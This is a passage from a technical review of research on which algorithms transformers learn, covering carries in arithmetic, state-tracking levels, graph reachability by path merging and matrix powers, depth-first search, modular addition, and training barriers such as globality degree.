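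Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this heuristic should get 97.4% of the first digits right, close to the 97.1% and 94.6% they measured for Gemma and Mistral without a worked example in the prompt. But their calculation assumes that all 19 possible column sums are equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum and occurs about 10% of the time, so the heuristic should score about 95%. Mistral's score is close to this, but Gemma's is higher than the heuristic would produce. The models still failed mainly in the cases where the heuristic predicts errors.

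Carries are larger in multiplication, up to 30 for two four-digit numbers. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer models to write the product directly. With a space between digits, the best of three models got 89% of the products exactly right. A single model without spaces got 1%. The model with spaces stored the incoming carry for each answer digit at the space before it, a position with no digit of its own to represent, and encoded the carry as an angle on a ring.

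To test whether the model used this, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the activations at one such position with those from a problem with the same column sum but a different carry. When they did this after the third, fourth and fifth layers, the answer digit for one middle column changed to match the new carry in 46%, 67% and 84% of cases. For the next column, the carry appeared first at a neighbouring answer position and later moved to the column's own position. A scan also passes intermediate results between positions, but they didn't identify the attention heads involved or how the model computes the carry, so the model could be using some other algorithm.

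### Four levels of state tracking

Carries and shuffles differ in how much of the old state an update depends on. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts finite systems into four levels, which this report illustrates with changes to a program's variables.

| Level | Typical update | Fixed-depth solution |
|---|---|---|
| Written once | set x to 4 permanently | yes |
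| Overwritten | set x to 4, later to 2 | yes |
| Changed from its own value | add 5 to x | yes |
| Copied or swapped | exchange x and y | not in general, unless TC0 = NC1 |

The last column applies to an idealised transformer that attends equally to all the best matches. Carries belong to the second level, since each column of digits either sets the carry or leaves it alone. The examples are only a rough guide, because shuffles of three objects belong to the third level even though they include swaps, while shuffles of five objects belong to the fourth. Parallel algorithm design therefore predicts a scan only for the fourth level and a shallower algorithm for the others.

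The paper also introduces a benchmark, StateBench, and uses it to train models with 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. The transformers learned the first two levels well at these lengths but didn't fully learn the fourth. Models with recurrent layers learned all four at the training lengths.

Differences in training feedback may help explain why this result differs from the success of Li and colleagues on S5. Their models received the correct state after every shuffle, while StateBench gives it only at the end. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of missing states by hiding a random share of the S5 states during training. As that share grew, transformers could fail to find a good solution, while a recurrent network continued to do well. StateBench sequences also mix swaps with new values and can be longer, which may also contribute to the difference.

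The benchmark is also hard for current commercial systems. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the first two levels, but their accuracy on the third and fourth fell to chance once inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. These reasoning models can write out intermediate steps, so their failures don't show which algorithm their layers carry out in a single pass.

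## Reachability in graphs: merging paths, matrix powers and degree counting

A vertex can have several successors, so a model looking for a path must work out which branch leads to the goal before taking the first step. Some trained transformers have learned something close to repeated squaring, the classical parallel method for reachability. Others follow edges one at a time or use a heuristic that ignores paths.

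### Searching several steps ahead

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles. The input lists a graph's edges in random order, followed by a start vertex and a goal vertex, and the model must output the next vertex on a path from the start to the goal. This is equivalent to a simple kind of proof search in which each edge is a rule, such as "if it is a bird, it has feathers", and the model outputs the next step of the proof.

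They measure difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps a model has to search before it can tell which branch is right:

L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|),

where P is the path to the goal and the Sᵢ are the other paths from the start that don't meet P again. The formula takes a minimum because there are two ways to settle the question. The model can follow the right branch to the goal, or it can follow every wrong branch to its end. If the goal is ten steps away but the only other branch stops after two, the lookahead is two.

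Finding a path in a random graph rarely takes much lookahead. In one simple random distribution, most examples had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 almost never occurred. A model trained on these graphs did badly on larger lookaheads, including some that occasionally appeared in its training data.

Saparov and colleagues therefore designed a balanced distribution in which every lookahead is equally common. To make a graph with lookahead L, they draw a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, then add other chains of about the same length that also leave the start. A model could still exploit this graph, because the start is the only vertex without an incoming edge and every other vertex has exactly one. So they add a chain that leads into the start, and some vertices with random connections. Finally, they shuffle the vertices' names.

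The main model had six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask. It was trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 vertices, which allows lookaheads of up to 20. After training on the balanced graphs, it was almost perfect on new graphs of every type tested.

### Rebuilding the computation for each input

To find out how the model did this, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that traces what the model computes on one graph at a time:

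1. They set each attention weight in the last layer to zero, or to a large value, and mark it as important if this lowers the score of the model's answer.
2. In the earlier layers, they mark the weights that affect either the answer or an important weight in the last layer.
3. For each important weight, they find out which information it depends on. They replace one vertex's name with a name that isn't in the graph, or delete one position's encoding, and check whether the match between query and key changes.
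4. Starting from the first layer, they track which information has reached each position, and keep only the steps that lead to the answer.

The result is a diagram of the computation for that graph. They made 2,000 of these diagrams per model, 100 for each lookahead, and compared them with an algorithm they call path merging.

In path merging, the position for each vertex stores a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, attention finds a vertex at the boundary of this set and adds that vertex's own set. On the path 1→2→3→…→9, suppose every vertex already stores itself and its successor. Vertex 1 reads vertex 2's set and now has {1, 2, 3}. In the next layer it reads vertex 3's set, which has grown to {3, 4, 5}, and in the third it reads vertex 5's set and reaches 9, so three layers cover eight steps. The algorithm also works backwards, with each vertex storing the vertices that lead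 to it.

This is pointer doubling with sets in place of pointers. It differs from repeated squaring in graphs with many branches, because squaring merges the sets of all the frontier vertices at once, while merging with the set of one vertex can at most double a set's size.

An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every vertex on the path to the position where the model answers. Path merging explained almost all inputs in the trained models, but not in an untrained one. Saparov and colleagues point out that the models may also use other algorithms or heuristics on some inputs, since the test doesn't rule them out.

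### Merges smaller than the maximum

A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer. For example, joining {1, 2, 3, 4} with {4, 5} isn't maximal if a four-vertex set is available instead of {4, 5}. Many of the learned merges weren't maximal.

Saparov and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The largest lookahead isn't a power of two, and the model has more layers than it needs, so some merges can be small. Five doublings are enough for a lookahead of 20, and four are enough for a lookahead of 12.

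A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing larger. If the first layer only pairs up the two ends of each edge, five layers of maximal merges would cover 32 steps, so a model that had learned the textbook version would have handled every lookahead up to 20. Parallel algorithm design thus predicted the mechanism but overestimated how far it would generalize beyond the training data.

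### Larger graphs and larger models

Training became less reliable as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer models from 14 random starts for each maximum graph size. The share that reached at least 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution after 236 million examples fell towards zero for the largest graphs.

They then fixed the maximum at 31 vertices and varied the size of the model. Larger models got through the first part of training faster, but model size had no clear relation to the number of examples needed to solve the task. Masked models with a more modern position encoding gave the same result. Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger scale won't produce robust search under standard training, though they say it might in *much* larger models.

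A lack of layers can't explain these failures. A graph with 31 vertices allows a lookahead of at most 15, which takes four doublings, so eight layers are more than enough. Weights that solve the task exist, but training often doesn't find them.

Writing out intermediate steps helped only partly. In one version of the task, the model predicted the next vertex of a depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes and then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for all the graph sizes tested, but larger graphs still took more training. Larger models needed fewer examples for this version, but more computation in total.

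Two later studies qualify the claim about scale. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) trained models of several sizes on star-shaped graphs, in which several chains leave the start and one of them ends at the goal. Larger models generally needed fewer examples to reach high accuracy. However, these graphs are much simpler than the balanced ones, because the only choice is at the start and the path back from the goal never forks.

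The other study, *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025), changes the task. Each four-layer model was trained on a single fixed graph. Its input was just two vertices, and it had to learn from examples whether a path leads from one to the other. On a grid of 100 vertices, with all edges pointing right or up, accuracy on new pairs improved with longer vectors and approached 100%. On ten separate chains of ten vertices each, longer vectors didn't help.

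Roy and Saparov suggest that the models place each vertex at a point in space and compare coordinates. On the grid, a path leads from u to v exactly when v is at least as far right and at least as far up as u. Two coordinates are also enough for any number of separate chains, although Roy and Saparov argue that chains have no such simple arrangement. For example, A→B→C can have the coordinates (1, 4), (2, 5), (3, 6), and D→E→F can have (4, 1), (5, 2), (6, 3). Both coordinates rise along each chain, but moving from any vertex in one chain to any vertex in the other raises one coordinate and lowers the other.

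So the failure on chains is probably another case in which a simple solution exists but training doesn't find it. Their results with larger graphs support this. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 vertices in total and about 80% for 100, but it came close to 100% for 200 or more. Longer chains provide more connected pairs to learn from. These results don't involve merging paths, so they are little evidence of whether scale helps with graphs that a model sees for the first time in its input.

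### How one attention layer can triple the distance

Ye and colleagues studied a model that has to decide, for every pair of vertices in an undirected graph, whether a path connects them. Their theory covers a simplified transformer that has no feed-forward networks and in which each layer appends its output to the vectors instead of adding it. The position for vertex i starts with row i of the adjacency matrix, which marks the vertex itself and its neighbours.

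When the keys are fixed names, a lookup can at most double the distance covered. In this model, the query, the key and the value can all be sets. Suppose each set covers m steps. Attention compares the set at i with the set at k, and the score is positive if they have a vertex in common, which happens whenever i and k are at most 2m steps apart. Vertex i then receives k's set, which extends m steps further, so it now covers 3m steps. In matrix form, the layer computes

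Aᵐ · Aᵐ · Aᵐ = A³ᵐ,

where A is the adjacency matrix with self-loops.

On a chain of ten vertices, vertex 1 starts with the set {1, 2}. This overlaps with vertex 3's set, {2, 3, 4}, so after one layer vertex 1 reaches vertex 4. By then vertex 7's set runs from 4 to 10. It overlaps with vertex 1's set, {1, 2, 3, 4}, so after the second layer vertex 1 reaches vertex 10, nine steps away.

The same method would work in a directed graph if each position also stored the vertices that lead to it and used them as its key. In an undirected graph, one set serves both purposes.

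With L layers, the model can therefore handle any graph in which every connected component has a diameter of at most 3^L. Setting every weight matrix to the identity achieves this. Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of nonnegative weights does better when the graph has at least (7/3)·3^L + 2 vertices.

- Some models give a positive score, on at least one graph, to two vertices that aren't connected. Tracing this mistake back through the layers shows that it depends on only a few vertices, at most 4·3^(L−1). One can keep those vertices and their edges and arrange the others into a path of 3^L + 1 steps. Without negative weights nothing can cancel the mistake, so the model also fails on the new graph.
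- Other models never make this mistake. In these, information can spread only between vertices whose sets really overlap, so the distance at most triples per layer. They miss two connected vertices that are 3^L + 1 steps apart.

Trained models matched this capacity closely, even though their weights could be negative. Two-layer models were at least 99% accurate for connected vertices up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer models for vertices up to 27 steps apart, but neither was reliable beyond its limit. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 steps. The capacity prediction is unusually precise because it gives the exact number of steps, not just a rate of growth, but it depends on vectors long enough to hold a whole row of the adjacency matrix.

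### Matrix powers and degree counting in the same weights

The names of the vertices don't matter for connectivity, so exchanging two names in the input should exchange them in the output and change nothing else. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer has this symmetry, its weight matrix consists of blocks of a very simple form, aI + bJ. I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix in which every entry is 1. In the first layer, for the blocks that compare rows of the adjacency matrix, the attention score between vertices i and k is

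sᵢₖ = a · (number of vertices in both sets) + b · dᵢdₖ,

where dᵢ is the size of i's set, meaning its number of neighbours plus one.

The part with a follows paths, because it is positive only if the two sets overlap. Over several layers it computes powers of the adjacency matrix. The part with b multiplies the sizes of the two sets, so it gives a high score to any two vertices with many edges, whether or not a path connects them. This degree heuristic works in random graphs because vertices with many edges usually belong to the same large component.

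The standard two-layer models that failed on two separate chains were trained on random 20-vertex graphs whose vertices average about 1.5 edges. Most vertices in a chain have two edges, so the heuristic would tend to treat vertices from different chains as connected.

The same models also failed on two separate cliques of ten vertices each, in which every vertex has an edge to all the others in its clique. This failure is more telling because every connected pair is one step apart, so the input already contains the full answer. For two vertices in different cliques, the a part of the score is zero, but the b part is b · 10 · 10, the same as for two vertices in one clique.

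Trained models with the simplified design developed weights close to this form. In a one-layer model, both parts grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps. The path-following part then kept growing, while the degree part shrank but didn't disappear.

### Why hard graphs strengthen the heuristic

Increasing b raises the scores of connected and unconnected pairs alike. Whether training increases it depends on which effect on the error is larger. Up to a constant factor, Ye and colleagues show that a small increase in b changes the error by

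(sum of Dᵢⱼ over unconnected pairs) − (sum of Dᵢⱼ · (1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ over connected pairs).

Here Dᵢⱼ is how much the increase raises the output for the pair, and pᵢⱼ is the model's predicted probability that the pair is connected. The first sum penalizes false connections and the second rewards true ones. Gradient descent increases b when the reward is larger than the penalty.

The reward depends strongly on what the model already gets right. The factor (1 − pᵢⱼ)/pᵢⱼ is about 0.01 when pᵢⱼ is 0.99, which leaves almost nothing to gain, but it is 19 when pᵢⱼ is 0.05.

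The model's capacity affects what it learns. When all connected vertices are at most 3^L steps apart, the path-following part can raise every pᵢⱼ close to 1. The reward for b then fades, the penalty from disconnected graphs remains, and b falls to zero. When connected vertices are further apart, the path-following part gives them no score. Their pᵢⱼ stays low unless b raises it, so the reward for b stays large. Connected graphs beyond the model's capacity strengthen the heuristic most, because they contain no unconnected pairs, which are the source of the penalty.

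The argument also explains why both parts grow early in training. Every pᵢⱼ is low at first, so training strengthens b even on easy graphs.

This doesn't explain everything. Ye and colleagues also used the same random graphs to train standard transformers with more than two layers, which failed in the same way. By their formula, three layers can cover 27 steps, and no path in a 20-vertex graph is longer than 19. Every training graph would then be within capacity, so the heuristic should have faded. Either these deeper models had a lower capacity than the formula gives, or something else kept the heuristic in place.

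### Removing the hard graphs from training

The theory suggests fixing this by training only on graphs within the model's capacity. Ye and colleagues first tried this on the simplified one-layer model, and the path-following part grew to almost 100% of the weights, measured by their squared size. They then trained a standard two-layer transformer only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. This model generalised to the two chains and the two cliques.

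Removing too many graphs is also harmful. A one-layer model has a capacity of 3. When Ye and colleagues trained it only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2, it solved chains up to that length but failed on three-step chains. With a limit of 4, it had trouble with both. A limit of 3, equal to the capacity, worked best. Including a few graphs beyond capacity did little damage, and the model still solved the chains perfectly as long as the path-following part made up more than about 90% of the weights.

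The remedy requires knowing the model's capacity in advance. A growth rate such as "order of log D layers" isn't precise enough to set the limit, so an exact theorem about depth is of practical use here. However, one can choose training graphs this way only when one can measure each example's difficulty.

In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in a looped transformer with one attention layer. Each loop again triples the distance. They trained it with three loops on chains of four vertices and ran it on two separate chains of 16. It identified every connection correctly with six loops but failed with fewer or more.

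Fifteen steps are well within the 27 that three loops cover. But this model works with averages, like a random walk that spreads along the chain, and the walk needs much longer to spread evenly than to reach the far end. This explains why it needs extra loops. Too many are harmful because training leaves a small bias. After t loops, the part of the model's state that depends on the graph has been multiplied by

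γ^((3^t − 1)/2),

while a uniform part, which treats all vertices as equally connected, stays the same. Yang and colleagues proved that training makes γ slightly smaller than 1 if some of the structure of the training graphs is still unresolved after the last training loop. With γ = 0.999, for example, the factor is 0.99 after three loops, 0.70 after six and only 0.04 after eight. By then the uniform part dominates and the model starts to connect everything. Training with more loops brings γ closer to 1, and in experiments on random graphs it widened the range of loop counts that worked.

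### Climbing a tree one step per layer

A model with the same number of layers as the path-merging model learned a mostly serial algorithm. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer masked transformer on binary trees with 16 vertices. The input lists the edges in random order, then the goal (always a leaf), then the root. The model writes out the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of new trees.

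Each vertex has only one parent, so the path up from the goal is a chain, whereas a search down from the root would meet a fork at many vertices. The model therefore works upward. Its first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of the edge's end. At the position where the model answers, each later layer then moves one vertex up the path, starting from the goal, so six layers give five steps.

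To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of one layer's attention head with its output on a different tree. Both trees had the same vertex at the height the head should have reached, for example three edges above the goal in the fourth layer. If the head's output encodes only that vertex, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the model kept close to 100% of its performance.

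When a path was too long to trace in five steps, the model traced several partial paths in parallel. It used positions whose own content it no longer needed, such as commas, as working memory. At each of these positions it traced a path upward from a different vertex, and the last layers joined these partial paths to the one that began at the goal. Overwriting these positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps and very little on paths of five, but clearly changed the model's answers on longer ones.

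The last two layers also favoured children of the current vertex that weren't leaves, a heuristic that helps when the goal is still far away.

This fits the pattern from the chain-following experiments, in which parallel computation appeared only where a serial solution was too long. Even in the parallel part, the model built each partial path one step at a time and then merged them, whereas pointer doubling would merge paths in every layer. Five layers of doubling would cover 32 steps, and no path in a 16-vertex tree has more than 15, so the model had enough layers to solve every tree by doubling, without a heuristic.

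The causal mask may be the reason. As in the six-entry list, it blocks about half the lookups that doubling needs, and only the positions at the end can read the whole tree. Saparov and colleagues' six-layer model had no mask, so every vertex could merge with every other. Their training data also required deep search much more often. Training the same model on the same trees with and without a mask would show how much of the difference the mask causes.

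### Depth-first search with and without lookahead

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi analyse a model that writes out a depth-first search as its chain of thought, one vertex at a time. They measure the model's size as the number of heads times vector length times numerical precision. They prove that a single attention layer can do this search on dense graphs with N vertices only if its size grows as N². With two layers, a size of order N log N is enough.

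In the two-layer construction, the first layer copies each token to the next position. The second has two competing heads. The forward head gives a high score to every child of the current vertex that the search hasn't visited. The backtracking head gives a lower score to the vertex from which the search arrived. The model therefore moves forward whenever it can and backs up otherwise. This is a serial algorithm that uses the written steps as its record of where it has been.

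With more layers, the model can check before each move which children can reach the goal within a certain distance. One layer prepares the edges, another collects each vertex's neighbours, and the last chooses the move. Each remaining layer doubles the distance. With k ≥ 3 layers, the model looks ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) steps, which is 9 steps for six layers and 513 for twelve. The construction needs unmasked attention. The model doesn't necessarily take the shortest path, because it only checks whether a child is close enough to the goal.

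Ma and Sojoudi wrote the weights for these lookahead layers by hand. Their theorem about training covers only the two-layer model, with the first layer and the second layer's value and output weights held fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only the matrices that match queries with keys in the second layer. The training data consists of one small graph with its vertices renamed in every possible way. Under these conditions, the model learns to make valid moves on every graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, the model chose a valid move after training in all 64,325 situations tested, which were taken from 300 random graphs.

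These restrictions may explain why the theorem's result is more favorable than those of Saparov and colleagues' experiments, in which models learning depth-first search needed more training as the graphs grew. Those models had to learn all their weights, including the ones that Ma and Sojoudi set in advance. It is still unknown whether gradient descent would find the lookahead layers. The closest evidence is the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found, where many merges fell short of doubling.

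## Why training reaches some algorithms and not others

Counting rounds rules out algorithms that need more layers than a model has, but it doesn't help predict which of the remaining algorithms the model will learn. There can be many of these, including some that aren't in any textbook on parallel computing. Models have learned such algorithms for two simple tasks, modular addition and finding shortest paths.

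### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the models used trigonometry, whereas a programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 59 if the result was 59 or more.

They turned each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa). On an ordinary clock, w is 30 degrees. In the Clock algorithm, the model then multiplies the coordinates of the two points:

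cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

and similarly for the sine. This gives the point at the angle of the sum. The model scores every possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the sum.

In the Pizza algorithm, the model averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a clock, the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies on the same line through the centre as the midpoints of 11 and 2, 12 and 1, and every other pair that adds up to 1. The model finds the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, and its score for c is

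|cos w(a − b)/2| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other. On a clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their different sums. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles with different values of w compensated for this, because different pairs were nearly opposite on each. With only one circle left, the accuracy of a Pizza model fell to 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%.

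Zhong and colleagues changed which algorithm models tended to learn by weakening attention, mixing the learned attention weights with constant ones. Models with strong attention tended to learn the Clock, which needs multiplication, while those with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which a feed-forward network computes easily. Wider models needed stronger attention before they tended to learn the Clock.

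Most models learned neither. Only 34% of the one-layer models that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles, and 6% to 12% of models with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and it isn't clear how those solutions work. Adding two numbers takes a single round, so we can't use the number of rounds to predict which of these methods a model will learn.

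### Shortest paths from distances between edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer masked transformers to write out a shortest path between two vertices of an undirected graph with up to ten vertices. The models were right on 99.42% of new graphs but showed no sign of using the classical shortest-path methods.

Instead, the first layer gave each edge a vector, and edges close to each other in the graph had similar vectors. The distances between these vectors closely matched those from a spectral embedding (the correlation was 0.92). Spectral embedding is a standard technique that uses the eigenvectors of a matrix to give each item a few coordinates, so that neighbouring items get similar values. Here the items are edges, and two edges are neighbours if they share a vertex. In the second layer, some heads attended to the edges at the current vertex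 and others to the edges at the goal. Cohen and colleagues turned these observations into an algorithm:

1. Collect the edges at the current vertex and the edges at the goal.
2. Measure the distance between each edge in the first group and each edge in the second.
3. Follow the edge at the current vertex that is closest to any edge at the goal, and repeat from there.

This algorithm, run without the neural network, found a shortest path in 99.32% of the test cases. The close match with the model's accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used more coordinates for the about 20% of graphs where one per edge was not enough.

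A prediction about model size is better evidence. Cohen and colleagues reasoned that each vector must contain more numbers than the graph has edges, and a ten-vertex graph can have up to 45 edges. Models with vectors of 64 numbers learned the task, while a model with 32 failed. The smaller model succeeded when the graphs had at most 25 edges, but not when they had up to 35. Knowing the algorithm let the researchers predict capacity correctly, but they had to look inside a trained model first, and the prediction was about width instead of depth.

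A prediction based on parallel algorithm design would have been Ye and colleagues' method of merging sets, since two layers of it cover nine steps, the longest a shortest path can be in a ten-vertex graph. The causal mask may have made training less likely to reach merging here, because it stops edges early in the list from attending to later ones.

### Algorithmic alignment

The best-known general theory of which algorithms a network learns easily comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* They treat a network as a set of modules, such as small feed-forward networks. The network aligns with an algorithm if replacing each module with one step of the algorithm gives the right answer, and if every step is easy to learn. For n modules and steps f₁ to fₙ, the network aligns with value M if

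n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ, ε, δ) ≤ M.

C(fᵢ, ε, δ) is the number of training examples needed to learn the step fᵢ to within error ε with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller M means better alignment.

The main example is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a starting vertex to every other vertex. Each vertex v repeatedly updates its distance to the smallest value of d(u) + w(u, v), where u is a neighbour, d(u) is the neighbour's current distance and w(u, v) is the length of the edge between them. A graph neural network already loops over all vertices and their neighbours, so its modules have to learn only this update, whereas a plain feed-forward network would have to learn the entire loop.

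Xu and colleagues proved that M examples are enough to learn the whole task with error of order ε and failure probability of order δ. This implies that, for summing the squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, the bound on the number of examples is about ℓ² times larger for a plain feed-forward network than for a graph network. The graph network learns a single comparison and reuses it for every pair.

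The theorem assumes that the modules learn one after another, each with the correct intermediate results as labels. Whoever supplies those labels has already chosen the algorithm, so the theorem is much less useful for predicting what a transformer will learn. For chains of 16 hops, the formula favours pointer doubling, which needs 6 layers of lookups, over a serial solution, which needs 17. If every lookup is equally hard to learn, M is almost three times smaller for doubling. This result limits how many examples it takes to learn doubling with the labels, but leaves open whether training would find it without them.

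In Xu and colleagues' experiments, networks did follow the predicted pattern without such labels. On tasks like shortest paths, only graph networks with enough iterations did well on new examples. *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022) notes that the proof is also limited to very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training.

### Teaching networks parallel algorithms

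In *Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, Engelmayer, Georgiev and Veličković (2023) compared how well graph networks learn serial and parallel algorithms for the same task. They trained four network designs on inputs with up to 16 items and tested them on inputs with 64. The table gives the range of scores across the four designs.

| Task | Serial algorithm | Score | Parallel algorithm | Score |
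|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value's place in a sorted list | Binary search | 3–80% | Compare all items at once | 100% |
| Sorting | Bubble sort | 29–58% | Odd–even sort | 34–78% |
| Finding groups of vertices that can all reach each other | Two depth-first searches | 26–35% | Search forwards and backwards from one vertex at a time | 41–82% |

Odd–even sort, a parallel version of bubble sort, compares neighbouring items, first the pairs that start at odd positions and then those that start at even ones, and swaps any pair that is out of order. Training a model on it took less than a quarter as long as training one on bubble sort. Sorting scores varied so much between runs that odd–even sort's lead is uncertain, and one of the model designs did better with bubble sort when the vectors were very short.

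Engelmayer and colleagues suggest that serial algorithms are hard to learn because most positions sit idle. The network must learn to carry an idle position's contents through every layer unchanged while ignoring the messages it receives. But the share of busy positions explains only part of the results. In the worst case, the parallel algorithm for grouping vertices keeps as few positions busy as the serial one, yet it scored much higher. It probably helped that every vertex can apply the same update in every round without harming the result, while in a depth-first search each vertex has to wait its turn.

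The experiment shows that parallel algorithms are often easier to imitate, which is some reason to expect them in trained models. But these networks were trained to reproduce the algorithm's intermediate states, so the experiment doesn't test which algorithm they would learn without those targets.

### When the architecture supplies the step

Alignment predicts best when the network's built-in operations leave little to learn. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) studied a two-layer graph network in which every vertex takes the minimum over its neighbours' messages, as Bellman–Ford requires. They trained it with a penalty on large weights that drives unnecessary weights to zero. Earlier theoretical work had shown that under these conditions the network must learn Bellman–Ford, and that ten weights are enough.

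He and colleagues scored each of the network's 18,240 connections by how much it affected the output and recovered exactly these ten. On their own, the ten connections were slightly more accurate than the full network, and removing them from the full network ruined its accuracy. The network reached good accuracy on new graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, using a larger version of the circuit. The penalty took about 2,000 more passes to trim it down.

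The prediction failed when the network also had to output which vertices were reachable. The textbook method is a separate breadth-first search. The network instead multiplied its internal value for the distance by −0.29, added 2.65, and classified the vertex as reachable if the result was positive. Training reused the distance because this took only one more connection and was simpler than learning another algorithm. A vertex far enough away would be classified as unreachable, although the network made no such mistakes on the test graphs. *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms* (2019) had found that learning these two tasks together works better than learning them separately, and this kind of reuse may be the reason.

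Transformers have no built-in minimum operation, but restricting their attention can favour one kind of algorithm. In *Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues, 2024), the attention weights depend only on positions, not content. This suits a scan but not pointer doubling, in which each lookup depends on the result of the last.

Such a transformer can still express both. Back de Luca and colleagues proved that it can simulate R rounds of the cluster model MPC on N machines with 2R log N layers, rounding the logarithm up. After training, the restricted models did much better than standard ones on running sums, running minimums, sorting and similar tasks when the numbers were larger than any in training. But they did worse on chains of three hops, for which standard transformers needed only three layers. The researchers suspect that weights for following chains exist but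 are hard to reach through training.

### Why a long chain gives no early signal

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case of this difficulty in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*. The model is given either one ring of 2n vertices or two rings of n, and has to tell whether two vertices are connected. This is essentially the problem behind the cycle conjecture. In the single ring, the two vertices are always n steps apart, so about log n layers are enough.

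Suppose n is 4 and the graph is the ring A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H→A. The question is whether A and E are connected. Each edge has an opposite edge:

- A→B and E→F
- B→C and F→G
- C→D and G→H
- D→E and H→A

Now suppose a learner considers only three edges, such as A→B, F→G and D→E. Three edges can touch at most three of the four pairs, so at least one pair remains unseen, here C→D and G→H. Swapping the ends of these two edges gives C→H and G→D. The three edges the learner considered are unchanged, but the graph now consists of two rings, A→B→C→H→A and E→F→G→D→E, and A and E are no longer connected.

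Each graph with one ring matches exactly one graph with two rings in this way, so any three edges are equally likely under either answer. A rule that uses only three edges therefore can't do better than guessing. With n = 20, the same is true of any 19 edges, so a model that has learned to combine 10 of them correctly gets no reward for it.

Abbe and colleagues define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of tokens that give a first hint of the answer. Tokens give a hint if, together with a count of how often each token occurs, they carry an amount of information about the answer that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n. For the ring task, the globality degree is at least n. They conjecture that a standard transformer of reasonable size can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as n grows.

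They proved part of the negative half, for a version with one ring of 3n vertices or three rings of n. The theorem shows that gradient descent, under technical limits on step size and precision, learns nothing useful about the answer when the transformer has no causal mask, starts from random weights, and grows in size as a power of n. The proof considers the many other tasks produced by swapping labels in the input. These tasks are almost unrelated, so no single function can match more than a few of them, and the gradient contains almost no information about which one is the real task.

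In experiments, the number of training steps needed to learn the task grew very fast with n. A model with 10 million weights didn't learn it for n = 7 within 100,000 training steps of 512 new examples each, even though three rounds of doubling are enough to cover a path of seven steps.

A low globality degree doesn't guarantee that a transformer will learn the right algorithm. On random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps, apparently by using the number of edges at each vertex. The rings remove this kind of early signal.

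### Learning the short chains first

For k-fold composition, which alternates k reorderings from the input with k hidden ones, both the barrier to training and the way around it have been proved. Wang and colleagues consider learners that can use only averages over the training data, each accurate to within some tolerance τ. Gradient descent works roughly like this, because a gradient is an average over examples. If the reorderings are of N items and every example has full length k, any such learner needs either at least N^Ω(k) averages or a tolerance of at most N^−Ω(k), where Ω(k) means a number that grows at least in proportion to k. Reaching a tolerance of τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so either the number of averages or the number of examples must grow exponentially with k. With unlimited computing time, roughly Nk examples would be enough.

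If training starts with single compositions and moves on to lengths 2, 4, 8 and so on up to k, about k⁴N⁶ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The same number is enough if all these lengths are mixed together from the start, because the layers still learn in order. An untrained layer attends equally to every position, so its output is an average that carries no information about the answer. The next layer then has nothing to match, and its gradient is zero. Once the first layer has learned single compositions, the second layer's gradient is no longer zero and it learns to combine them in pairs. Later layers follow in the same way.

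Wang and colleagues give the clearest proof that gradient descent can reach a doubling algorithm, but they fixed the value matrices to fit the doubling construction and trained each layer on the result that doubling should produce there. The proof therefore doesn't show that training is more likely to produce doubling than a serial solution. They also trained a standard transformer with Adam, without these aids. It learned fourfold composition from 100,000 examples of lengths 1, 2 and 4, but failed when all the examples had length 4.

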